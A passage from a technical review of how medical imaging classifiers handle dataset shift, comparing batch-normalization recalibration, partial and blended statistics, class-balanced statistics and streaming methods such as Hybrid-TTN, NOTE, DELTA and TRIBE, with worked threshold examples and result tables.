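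The possible shifts depend on where the labels come from. A biopsy result reflects a disease that affects how the image looks, and that disease can become more common or take a different form. A radiologist's outline is based on the image, and someone else might draw it differently. Castro and colleagues therefore apply prevalence and manifestation shift to tasks like predicting a biopsy result, population and annotation shift to tasks like outlining, and acquisition shift to both.

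They also discuss how to handle each kind of shift. A prevalence shift can be corrected using known class proportions. Under a population shift, a model that fits well should work without changes, provided the training data cover the new patients. Annotation shift may require relabelling, and manifestation shift can't be corrected without strong assumptions about its form. For acquisition shift, they suggest harmonizing the images or adapting the model, but warn that adaptation may fail or do harm if prevalence changes too.

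A prevalence shift can occur within a single hospital. Castro and colleagues point out that developers create one when they balance the classes for training or select image patches that contain lesions.

Real datasets often combine several shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that scanner, prevalence and population all differ between its retinal training set and its two test sets. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that methods designed for a single type of shift can fail when several occur together.

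### When the device and the diagnoses change together

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a combined change can be. The researchers developed a classifier with 11,259 images, mostly taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and tested it on 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection. Benign moles made up 70% of the development images but 18% of the smartphone images. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, went from 5.3% to 61.4%.

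The macro-F1 score, which averages precision and recall across the four diagnoses, fell from 74.3 out of 100 on the internal test images to 54.9 on the smartphone images. To measure how much of the 19.4-point gap came from the mix of diagnoses, Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from each set, without changing the model's predictions. The gap shrank to 14.8 points, so about a quarter of it came from the mix of diagnoses. The rest came from the cameras, the patients and everything else that differed, and the researchers do not attribute it to the device alone.

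This comparison needed a diagnosis for every smartphone image, so a hospital with unlabelled images couldn't have made it. It also worked only because the model's statistics stayed fixed, which meant the class mix could affect the score but not the prediction for any individual image. If the researchers had recalibrated on the smartphone collection, the carcinomas would have dominated the new statistics and changed the predictions, and balancing the classes afterwards would not have undone that. They did not test recalibration, but the one-class experiments on photographs suggest it would have made the model more likely to miss carcinomas.

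### Identifying the type of shift automatically

Even without labels, a hospital can look for signs that a change of scanner would leave but a change in prevalence would not. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that uses this idea to classify shifts as prevalence shift, covariate shift (which here includes changes of scanner and of patient demographics), or a mixture of the two.

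The procedure compares new images with a reference set of 1,000 to 2,000 images, or 1,000 mammography examinations, from the data used to validate the model. It has six steps:

1. Compare the model's predicted probabilities on the new and reference images, with one statistical test per class.
2. Compare the images' features. These come from a second network that learned without labels, so they also describe aspects of an image that have nothing to do with the disease. If none of the tests in these two steps is significant, after allowing for their number, report no shift.
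3. Otherwise, estimate the new prevalence from the model's predictions.
4. Resample the reference set to have that prevalence.
5. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, report a prevalence shift.
6. If they still differ, compare the predictions again. Report a mixed shift if their difference was significant before resampling and has now disappeared, and a covariate shift in all other cases.

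Tests that compare predictions and tests that compare features complement each other. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing predictions detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features detected at least 80% with every trained feature network. Comparing features detected fewer than half of prevalence changes on average, and comparing predictions did much better.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on pneumonia in two chest X-ray collections, breast density in mammograms from six scanners, and diabetic eye disease in three combined retinal collections. They created shifts by resampling the images and repeated each test 200 times.

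| Shift | Test images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (mammograms: 1,000) | 89% |
| Mixed, all datasets | 1,000 | 85% |
| Mixed with scanner, PadChest X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |
| Mixed with sex, PadChest X-rays | 1,000 | 75% |
| Mixed with scanner, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |

Errors matter most for mixed shifts. If the procedure misclassifies a mixed shift as a pure covariate shift, a hospital that acts on the result would recalibrate even though prevalence has also changed.

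The procedure's logic makes some mistakes of this kind likely. Step 3 assumes that each class still looks the same, which is the assumption that turned 50% into 19% at the new-scanner hospital. Step 6 reports a mixed shift only if resampling removes the difference in predictions. If the scanner distorts the predictions as well, some difference may remain, and the procedure then reports a covariate shift alone. The opposite error is also possible. If a scanner raises scores as extra disease would, the procedure can report a mixed shift even though prevalence has not changed.

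Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't separate a new scanner from a new patient population. The distinction matters because a model may need no adjustment for a new population. Rare diseases present another difficulty. At a prevalence of 0.6%, 1,000 screening images contain about six with cancer. Doubling the prevalence would add only about six more, probably too few for these tests to detect. Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography experiments avoided this problem because they classified breast density, which every image has.

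The procedure can still help a hospital decide what to investigate. A strong difference in features that remains after resampling is good evidence that something other than prevalence has changed, though prevalence may have changed too.

### Information that breaks the tie

If the hospital knows its prevalence, the two equations have only two unknowns left. With p = 10%, they give a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, so the scanner has not changed. With p = 50%, they give a scale of 0.746 and an offset of −0.819. The hospital can then calculate the statistics that the source's mix of patients would have produced on the hospital's scanner, and use those in the layer. This requires the developers to supply each channel's healthy and diseased averages, which models don't normally include.

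A rough estimate of prevalence may be good enough. If the low-prevalence hospital estimated that 15% of its patients were ill when the true share was 10%, its threshold would be 1.26 instead of 1.5, and false positives would rise from 7% to 10%. However, the estimate must be for the images in the batch, and the liver data showed that the share of diseased images can differ from the share of diseased patients.

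Images known to be healthy work in a similar way, because p is then zero and the mean and variance depend only on the scanner and the healthy population.

Labelling 20 healthy patients would usually be enough to tell the low-prevalence hospital from the new-scanner one. Healthy patients average 0 at the first and −0.82 at the second, and the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.2. Only labelled diseased patients would reveal a change in how the disease appears, but at a screening prevalence of 0.6%, finding 20 of them at random would mean labelling more than 3,000 women.

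Without labels, we have to assume something about the shape of each class's distribution. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift*, studied what happens when class proportions and class appearance both change. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) explains that the target appearance of a class generally cannot be identified from unlabelled data, but can be if it changes only in a restricted way, such as by a scale and an offset. Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, estimate such changes together with the new class proportions.

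In the example, the low-prevalence hospital's values have a skewness of 0.80 because a few diseased patients form a tail on one side, while the new-scanner hospital's values are symmetrical. A scanner that only scales and shifts the values can't change their skewness, so a few hundred images should be enough to tell the hospitals apart if the values for diseased and healthy patients are each normally distributed.

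The signal is much weaker for subtle disease. With D = 1, the skewness at 10% prevalence is only 0.06, and you would need about 6,000 images for that to be twice the sampling error. Healthy values in a real channel may also be skewed, and a nonlinear scanner could add skewness.

Correlations between channels provide another clue, because rescaling or shifting each channel separately doesn't change them. If two channels have D = 3 and independent noise, their correlation is 0.69 at 50% prevalence and 0.45 at 10%. It is also 0.45 at 90%, so correlation can't be used alone to distinguish a mostly healthy batch from a mostly diseased one. A noisier scanner would also lower the correlation.

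More flexible assumptions require other restrictions. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) defines a version where each class has its own scale and offset, which would allow the disease to change as well as the scanner. But if both classes are normally distributed, either class could then produce either hump of the histogram, so a prevalence of 10% would look the same as 90%.

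*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for recovering both the class proportions and the change in appearance. They include that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others and that every class occurs in the target. In breast screening, most batches of 64 fail the second of these conditions because they contain no cancer. If disease raises every value by 3, an all-healthy batch from a scanner that adds 3 to every value has exactly the same distribution as an all-diseased batch from the source scanner.

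## Adapting only some layers and channels

Recalibration normally replaces the statistics of every channel in the network. A hospital could instead replace the statistics of only the channels that respond mainly to the scanner, or move every channel's statistics only part of the way toward the values computed on its own images. Either approach corrects somewhat less for the scanner but reduces interference from the patient mix, so it works best if scanner and disease affect different channels.

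### Why deep layers absorb more of the class mix

The break-even rule applies to each channel separately. Suppose half the source patients were ill. In an early channel that detects edges, ill and healthy patients might differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, so an all-healthy batch moves the mean by 0.1. In a late channel with D = 3, the same batch moves the mean by 1.5. A scanner offset of 0.5 would justify recalibrating the early channel but not the late one.

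D tends to grow with depth because early filters respond to edges and colours that all classes share, while training separates the classes by the last layer. Vianna and colleagues pointed out that subtracting the mean of a single-class batch therefore moves that class towards the decision boundary mainly in the late layers.

For a pure change of brightness and contrast, recalibrating the first batch-normalization layer may be enough. If that layer directly follows the first convolution, recalibrating it gives all later layers their usual inputs, so recalibrating those too could only add prevalence error. Blur and noise are harder to remove. Schneider and colleagues compared source and target statistics across a ResNet-50 under such corruptions and found the largest gaps in both early and late layers, so leaving the late layers alone leaves some of the shift uncorrected.

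### Layer-by-layer tests on photographs

Burns and Steinhardt tested how layer depth affects recalibration in a network with 37 normalization layers. They recalibrated it on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from only some of the ten classes, but it could still answer with any of the ten. With a single class in the batch, recalibrating every layer brought accuracy below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 layers alone, but leaving early layers alone instead didn't help. The pattern also held on TinyImageNet, though which end of the network they left alone mattered less.

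Vianna and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-26 up to a chosen layer and varied the stopping point. On clean photographs from only a few classes, accuracy fell as they recalibrated more layers, slowly over the early layers and faster over the later ones. On noisy photographs, stopping somewhere between layers 8 and 15 was a good compromise. Stopping there did much better than keeping the source statistics when all ten classes were present, and much better than full recalibration when some were missing. They caution that the right stopping point isn't obvious in advance.

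They also checked which channels recalibration changes most. In each layer, they listed the 10% of channels whose statistics moved farthest, once for a batch with all classes and once for a batch with a single class. The two lists overlapped more in early layers than in late ones. But the lists for two different single classes, such as airplanes and cats, could differ substantially at any depth. A fixed list of channels to protect would therefore suit some batches better than others.

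### How Hybrid-TTN chooses channels

Vianna and colleagues built a method on these findings and called it Hybrid-TTN, where TTN stands for test-time normalization, their term for recalibration. It gives every channel a score for its sensitivity to each class c:

$$\text{score}_c=(\mu_S-\mu_c)^2+(\sigma_S-\sigma_c)^2.$$

Here μ_S and σ_S are the source statistics, and μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for source images of class c alone. The score is a squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The method then works as follows:

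1. Before release, the developers run labelled source images through the network one class at a time and store the scores.
2. At the new site, the method assumes that all classes are equally common and adds up each channel's scores with equal weights.
3. In each layer, the channels with the highest totals keep their source statistics and the others take those of the target batch. The share that keeps source statistics rises in a straight line from 0% in the first layer to 100% in the last.
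4. The network classifies the batch. These predictions serve as pseudo-labels, and their class shares replace the equal weights.
5. The method chooses channels again with the new weights, and the network makes its final predictions.

The method requires no tuning and no labels from the hospital. Its two passes take 0.89 seconds for 500 small photographs, compared with 0.39 seconds for plain recalibration.

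For a two-class diagnosis, the second pass may add little. In the one-channel model, the healthy and diseased scores both grow with D, so channels with the same spread s rank in the same order whatever the weights. The scores are also in each channel's raw units. With 50% source prevalence, a channel with D = 4 and s = 10 scores 4.0 and one with D = 3 and s = 1 scores 2.9, although the second separates the patients far better. Dividing each score by the channel's source variance would correct this.

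Vianna and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10 batches from a single class. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to using source statistics.

| Method | Clean | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recalibration | −75.1 | −42.2 |
| Depth rule with randomly chosen channels | −21.9 | −14.1 |
| Depth rule and scores, equal class weights | −14.1 | −1.3 |
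| Full method with pseudo-labels | −8.0 | +3.8 |
| True class shares instead of pseudo-labels | −7.8 | +8.1 |

The depth rule accounts for most of the improvement, even when the channels are chosen at random. Some of that improvement may come from leaving many channels unchanged, which the rule also does. Pseudo-labels worked almost as well as the true class shares on clean images but less well on corrupted ones, where the network's predictions were worse.

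The protection reduces the gain from recalibration only slightly on CIFAR-10 when the class mix is normal. With all ten classes and the strongest corruption, Hybrid-TTN gained 23.1 points and plain recalibration gained 25.2. The difference was larger on ImageNet batches drawn from 500 classes, where Hybrid-TTN gained 7.1 points and plain recalibration gained 10.7.

### Hybrid-TTN on liver ultrasound

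On the second hospital's ultrasound images, Hybrid-TTN helped greatly with one extreme batch and hardly at all with the other. These are the accuracies without added speckle:

| Images in the batch | Source statistics | Recalibrated | Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% fatty, the natural mix | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| 50% fatty | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| All healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| All fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

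Compared with source statistics, Hybrid-TTN gained 29.0 points on the all-healthy batch but lost 21.4 on the all-fatty one, nearly as much as the 24.0 that plain recalibration lost. On the natural mix, it gained only 0.9 points, while plain recalibration gained 5.6.

Even so, it restored the network's ability to distinguish the two extreme batches. It classified 36% of livers as fatty in the healthy batch and 75% in the fatty one, while the recalibrated network classified about three quarters as fatty in both. The one-channel model can convert these accuracies to effective thresholds. The scale below puts the average healthy liver at 0 and the average fatty liver at 1.46, estimated from the training hospital's results.

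| Statistics | Threshold, all-healthy batch | Threshold, all-fatty batch |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.40 | −0.37 |
| Recalibrated | −0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hybrid-TTN | 0.35 | 0.78 |

With plain recalibration, the threshold differs by 1.6 between the two batches. Hybrid-TTN cuts that difference to about 0.4, but its threshold in both batches is still higher than the 0.04 at the training hospital. Part of the 29-point gain therefore comes from a tendency to call fewer livers fatty, which lowers sensitivity in the fatty batch.

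This tendency disappeared with added noise. At the strongest speckle level, Hybrid-TTN classified 79% of healthy livers and 90% of fatty livers as fatty. At that level it beat the source statistics on both extreme batches, by 5.4 and 10.0 points, but it could barely distinguish healthy livers from fatty ones. A hospital couldn't predict from these results which way its own threshold would move.

### When disease looks like a scanner effect

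Some medical evidence suggests that scanner effects are strongest in early layers. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020) reports that retraining the first layers of a segmentation network on labelled target images worked better than retraining the last ones. When labels were scarce, it also worked better than retraining the whole network. *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes the research on this question as contradictory, but the two studies it cites both point to early layers, so the contradiction seems to be with the older practice of retraining the last ones.

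These studies don't address whether early layers are free of disease information, which shallow recalibration also requires. That assumption is much less reasonable for medical images than for photographs. Fatty liver makes the liver look brighter on ultrasound, and consolidation turns parts of the lung white on an X-ray. The assumption is reasonable for photographs because you can't tell much from a picture's average brightness about whether it shows a cat.

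If a disease only raises the brightness of the whole image, recalibrating the first layer removes that increase, just as it would remove one caused by a brighter scanner, and using source statistics in the deeper layers can't restore it. Hybrid-TTN doesn't prevent this because its depth rule recalibrates every channel in the first layer, regardless of score. In a ResNet-18, which has 20 normalization layers, it still recalibrates about 79% of the channels in the fifth layer.

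A small tumour causes less distortion. If it covers 1% of an image and D is 5, it moves that image's mean by 0.05 in an early channel, and the batch mean by less. Shallow recalibration should therefore suit small lesions that a network recognizes by shape better than diffuse disease that it recognizes by brightness or texture. The liver results fit this, since the threshold still rose when every liver was fatty, but nobody appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer test on ultrasound. Developers could easily check their own model by comparing the first layers' channels on healthy and diseased source images. If the channels differ clearly, leaving out the deep layers won't be enough to prevent the distortion.

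Choosing layers from the target images alone is riskier. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) describes a method for photographs that measures how far each layer's statistics have moved from the source and applies its adaptation only to layers with a large gap. Disease can cause the same gap. With D = 3 and a source prevalence of 50%, an all-healthy batch from the source's own scanner gives the same measured gap as an unchanged patient mix on a scanner with an offset of about 2. The method could therefore select the layers that respond most to disease.

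### Blending source and target statistics

A milder form of recalibration uses a weighted average of the two sets of statistics. Schneider and colleagues write the blended mean for a batch of n images as

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T,$$

and treat the variance in the same way. N acts as if the source statistics came from N extra images. They recommend values from 8 to 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. With N = 16, a single image was enough to cut the ImageNet-C error score from 76.7 to 71.4, whereas target statistics alone needed about eight images to beat the source.

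Let w be the weight on the target statistics. In the one-channel model, with the threshold t at the source mean and a scanner that adds b, the blend gives

$$t_{\text{eff}}=t+w\,(p_T-p_S)D-(1-w)\,b.$$

The middle term is the prevalence error, and the last is the remaining scanner effect. Lowering w shrinks the prevalence error and enlarges the remaining scanner effect by the same proportion. At w = 0.5, half of each is left.

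The table uses D = 3, a source prevalence of 50% and a threshold of 1.5.

| Target hospital | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prevalence, same scanner | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% prevalence, scanner subtracts 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% prevalence, scanner subtracts 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% prevalence, scanner adds 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the third row the two errors cancel, and an equal blend restores the original threshold. This can happen whenever scanner and prevalence shift the mean in the same direction. If they shift it in opposite directions, no blend improves on the better of the two extremes, and in the last row the weight makes no difference. Choosing w well requires knowing both the offset and the prevalence, which unlabelled images don't show. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that no single mixture worked best for all their segmentation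 networks.

Schneider and colleagues designed their blend to handle the noise in small batches, but its protection against a prevalence shift disappears as batches grow. With N = 16, the weight on the target statistics is one third for a batch of 8 and 97% for a batch of 500. At the hospital with 10% prevalence and the same scanner, the false-positive rate would be 14% with the small batch and 37% with the large one.

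A running average has a similar weakness. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes MixNorm, which estimates statistics for each new image and refines them with a moving average over earlier ones. The average smooths out chance differences between batches, but over time it comes to reflect the hospital's own patient mix, including any lasting difference in prevalence.

The method in *TTN*, by Lim and colleagues, learns a separate weight α for each channel. Before release, the developers alter the brightness, colour or texture of labelled source images and measure how much this changes the gradients of each channel's scale and offset. Sensitive channels start with a large α. Further training on the altered images then adjusts the weights, while the rest of the network stays frozen. The blended variance is

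$$\tilde\sigma^2=\alpha\sigma_T^2+(1-\alpha)\sigma_S^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2.$$

Schneider and colleagues leave out the last term, which is the extra variance from pooling two groups with different means. It corresponds to p(1 − p)D² for healthy and diseased patients.

The learned weights fell with depth, so source statistics dominated in the deep layers. This is much the same pattern as the depth rule of Hybrid-TTN, although the method used no information about class mix. The table shows the learned method's error rates on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 200, first in the usual mixed order and then sorted so that each batch held one class.

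| Statistics | Mixed classes | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Recalibrated | 14.5% | 77.6% |
| Blended by channel | 11.7% | 35.8% |

The blend beat both alternatives when classes were mixed. With sorted classes, it avoided most of the damage but still made almost twice as many errors as the unadapted network. The paper calls the method robust to class imbalance, which is fair only in comparison with full recalibration.

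A few labels can set the mixing weights more reliably. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* learns how to combine source and target statistics from as few as one labelled target image per class. Its smallest version learns four numbers per layer, or 80 for a ResNet-18, and then freezes the result, so the mix of patients in later batches no longer matters. The loss on the labelled images also penalizes any combination that removes the disease signal.

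### Networks without batch statistics

Some networks normalize each image on its own, so the other patients in the batch don't affect the result. Instance normalization does this channel by channel, layer normalization pools all the channels of the image, and group normalization pools them in several groups. All three compute their statistics the same way during training and use, so they need no recalibration. But developers have to choose them before training, and a hospital can't simply swap them into a finished model.

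Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues (2023), in *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts*, compared batch, group, layer and instance normalization on knee MRI. They trained an 18-layer network to recognize ligament injuries, meniscus tears and cartilage damage on clean scans, then tested it on scans with simulated artifacts. Group and layer normalization matched or beat batch normalization for most artifacts. Their AUC was 10 to 15 points higher with strong noise or electrical spikes, about 8 points higher with uneven brightness and 4 points higher with ghosting, but differed little with rigid patient movement. Recalibrating the batch-normalized network helped with noise and spikes but less with other artifacts. Instance normalization did worse than group and layer normalization in most cases.

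Madaan and colleagues did not vary the share of diseased patients, so their experiment tests only robustness to the scanner. Even on that question, results on photographs conflict with theirs. Schneider and colleagues measured an ImageNet-C error score of 72.4 for a group-normalized ResNet-50, compared with 76.7 for the batch-normalized version before recalibration and 62.2 after. Group normalization did better when they shuffled all the corruptions together, with an error rate of 57.3% against 60.9% for recalibration. A hospital that mixes images from several scanners in one batch is in a similar position. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also finds that, with Tent, group- and layer-normalized networks are less sensitive to batch size than batch-normalized ones.

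Dropping batch statistics doesn't remove the scanner effect, though. Nielen and colleagues trained a group-normalized ResNet-50 on lymph-node patches from one hospital and tested it at another, where 50.4% of patches contained tumour. Without adaptation, it labelled only 15.0% as tumour, so it must have missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. When they trained it further on unlabelled patches to make its predictions more confident, it labelled none of them as tumour.

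Lesion burden also remains a problem because the statistics still come from an image that contains the lesion. In the earlier calculation for a batch of one, a lesion with D = 5 that covers 40% of an image has a height of only 1.1 when its channel is normalized alone. Pooling channels reduces this effect. If one channel in a group of eight responds to the lesion and the others behave like healthy tissue, the lesion occupies 5% of the pooled values and its height is 3.2. If half the channels respond, it occupies 20% and its height falls to 1.8. As with instance normalization, the network can partly learn to allow for this.

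Pooling also weakens the scanner correction. A change of brightness generally adds a different constant to each channel, and one mean for a whole group can't remove all of them. Instance normalization can, but disease affects its statistics the most. In practice the difference may be small. Joshi and colleagues found that batch- and instance-normalized networks performed similarly when outlining breast tumours on MRI from a new site.

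Adapting these networks to a new hospital can make their outputs depend on batch composition again. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with batch, group or layer normalization. It stores the 0th to 100th percentiles of each channel's values on source images, then remaps the values of each target batch to match them. On moderately corrupted ImageNet photographs, the method raised the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 58.1%.

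Their proof that this can recover the original values assumes that source and target differ only by a corruption. If prevalence also differs, the method produces the false positives described earlier for matching whole distributions, even in a network that would otherwise have processed each patient independently.

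## Controlling which images set the statistics

A hospital can also recalibrate every channel fully and change which images supply the statistics. It can balance each batch to match the training proportions of healthy and diseased images, using the network's predictions in place of labels. Or it can compute the statistics only on images known to be healthy and compare them with the statistics of healthy training images.

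### Balancing by predicted class

The network first classifies the batch with its source statistics. For each predicted class k, the method computes a mean and a variance in every channel, then combines them using the class's share of the training data, π_k:

$$\mu_{\text{bal}}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\hat\mu_k,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{bal}}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\hat\sigma_k^2+\left(\hat\mu_k-\mu_{\text{bal}}\right)^2\right].$$

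The squared term is the variance due to the gap between classes, which was p(1 − p)D² in the one-channel model.

If every pseudo-label is correct, weighting the healthy and diseased images by their source proportions solves the problem. On a scanner with scale a and offset b, the healthy images average am + b and the diseased ones a(m + D) + b. The weighted mean is exactly aμ_S + b and the standard deviation is exactly aσ_S, whatever the hospital's own prevalence. Normalization then cancels the scanner effect and leaves the threshold where it was, as long as disease looks the same at both sites.

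Most published versions give every class equal weight, which is correct only if the classes were balanced in the training data. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier methods for imbalanced test data assume balanced training data. Fatty livers made up 84% of the liver network's training images. In the one-channel model fitted to that network's results, equal weights would raise false positives from 48% to 71%, even with perfect labels and no change of scanner.

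### How wrong pseudo-labels feed back

The low-prevalence and new-scanner hospitals from the earlier example are a good test of balancing because their images have the same mean and variance. The table shows the threshold balancing would produce at each hospital, on the source scanner's scale. The correct threshold is 1.5 at both.

| Statistics | Threshold, low prevalence | False positives | Threshold, new scanner | Sensitivity |
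|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.5 | 7% | 3.11 | 46% |
| Recalibrated | 0.3 | 38% | 1.5 | 93% |
| Balanced, one pass | 1.27 | 10% | 2.33 | 75% |
| Balanced, repeated | 0.74 | 23% | 1.5 | 93% |

One pass is a reasonable compromise at both hospitals. Balancing can distinguish them because the predicted groups depend on the histogram's shape, not only its mean and variance.

Repeating the process with new pseudo-labels each time helps at one hospital but does harm at the low-prevalence one, where 39% of the images that the network first labels as diseased are healthy. These mislabeled images pull the "diseased" mean down, which lowers the threshold, so more healthy images cross it and pull the mean down further. In this example, repeated balancing is the same calculation as k-means clustering with two clusters, which is known to divide groups badly when one is much larger than the other.

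### What balancing restored in RLSbench

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of these corrections. It forms 56 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. It tests each pair with the target's original class mix and with mixes redrawn at four levels of severity. With two random draws per setting, this gives 560 shifts. Recalibration applies only to the 430 shifts that use image datasets.

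When the class mix changed little, recalibration and most of the other adaptation methods often improved on the unadapted network. Nearly all of them, including recalibration, tended to be less accurate than the unadapted network when the change was most severe.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections. Re-sampling uses the unadapted network's predictions to draw equal numbers of images from each predicted class before computing the statistics. Apart from sampling noise, this is the single balanced pass described above with equal weights. Re-weighting does not change the statistics but applies prior correction using an estimate of the target's class mix.

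The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all levels of severity.

| Dataset | Unadapted | Recalibrated | With re-weighting | With re-sampling | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, lymph nodes | 77.0 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 89.1 | 89.2 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Entity13, photographs | 80.1 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 69.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
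| VisDA, synthetic to real | 53.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.9 |

On Camelyon, balancing the statistics by re-sampling added 2.8 points to recalibration, and correcting the outputs by re-weighting added another 0.8. But on the satellite images, recalibration with either method or both still did worse than the unadapted network, and on VisDA, re-sampling lowered accuracy slightly.

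The Camelyon result is the best evidence that balancing works on medical images, but it is an average over 30 shifts, ten of which use new images from the training hospitals. The average also includes the runs with an unaltered class mix. It may not reflect results in the most severe setting, which starts from half tumour and produces a tumour share below 5% or above 95% about half the time. When nearly every image belongs to one class, accuracy can also stay high even if the model misclassifies most images from the other class.

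At that most severe level, recalibration with both corrections often outperformed every other method tested. When the class mix barely changed, re-weighting sometimes slightly lowered the accuracy of recalibration.

### Streams of images

A scanner produces images one after another, so some methods, including NOTE, DELTA and TRIBE, update the statistics continuously. Their assumptions about the patients differ.

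*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) keeps a memory of 64 recent images with their predicted labels. Once the memory is full, a new image from a less common predicted class replaces a random image from the most common one. A new image from the most common class can replace only another of its own class, with a probability that falls as more images of that class arrive. After every 64 images, the method moves the network's statistics slightly towards those of the memory.

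On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs that arrived in runs of similar classes, the unadapted network had an error rate of 42.3%. Recalibration raised it to 73.4%, and NOTE lowered it to 21.1%. Using NOTE's memory alone in an ordinary batch-normalized network gave an error rate of 27.5%, close to the 25.8% for photographs in random order.

Class balancing may not be the reason, however. In the full system, a memory that ignored predicted classes and sampled evenly over time did just as well, at 20.5%. Every class was equally common over the whole stream, so this sampling already produced a balanced memory. At a hospital where prevalence stays low, the same sampling would reproduce the hospital's own patient mix.

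NOTE also replaces batch normalization with its own layer, which developers must add before training. The layer compares each image's mean with the stored one and removes any difference beyond four standard errors. In a 56 × 56 channel, four standard errors are 0.07 standard deviations. If a diffuse disease raises the channel's values across a whole image by one standard deviation, the layer removes 93% of that rise. The network trains with this layer, so it may learn to use other evidence. Gong and colleagues did not test NOTE on medical images.

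DELTA uses moving averages of the test statistics without any class information. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, write its normalization step as

$$v^*=\frac{v-\hat\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\hat\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\hat\sigma_{\text{avg}}},\qquad d=\frac{\hat\mu_{\text{batch}}-\hat\mu_{\text{avg}}}{\hat\sigma_{\text{avg}}}.$$

The batch statistics cancel, so the output is the value normalized by the moving averages. The longer form matters only when the method also trains the network's parameters, because it lets the training account for the normalization. Without the longer form, combining moving averages with Tent cut accuracy from 68.5% to 21.8% on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. DELTA uses predicted classes to give rare classes more weight in that training, but this doesn't balance the statistics.

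Moving averages work well when the class mix varies from batch to batch but evens out over time. On CIFAR-100 photographs grouped by class, moving averages were 63.5% accurate, compared with 53.5% for the unadapted network and 27.3% for recalibration. But they don't correct for a lasting difference in prevalence, and at the low-prevalence hospital they would eventually put the threshold at 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues found that lasting imbalance did little harm, but they tested it on datasets with 100 and 1,000 classes. When the most common of 100 classes is ten times as frequent as the rarest, it makes up only about 2.6% of the images. In a two-class diagnosis, one class can go from half the images to nearly all of them. Vianna and colleagues tested DELTA on batches from a single CIFAR-10 class, where it lost 75.1 points, the same as plain recalibration. They note that DELTA is designed for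 streams, and they gave it only one batch, so it had no other batches to average over.

TRIBE, from Su, Xu and Jia's *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), comes closest to the balancing formula. It keeps a running mean and variance for each predicted class and combines them with equal weights. The table gives error rates on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs when each method updates only the statistics. The column headings give the ratio of the largest class's size to the smallest's.

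| Statistics | Equal | 10 times | 100 times | 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 43.5% | 42.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Moving average, no class information | 29.5% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Balanced by predicted class | 24.7% | 30.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

With strong imbalance, the moving average did worse than no adaptation, while balancing kept most of its advantage. This is good evidence that correcting for lasting imbalance requires class information, at least when the network is right more often than not.

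When pseudo-labels are less reliable, Su and colleagues mix in an update that ignores class. They give it no weight on CIFAR-10, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet, where the unadapted network makes many errors. A hospital would have to choose this weight without knowing how accurate its network is on the new images.

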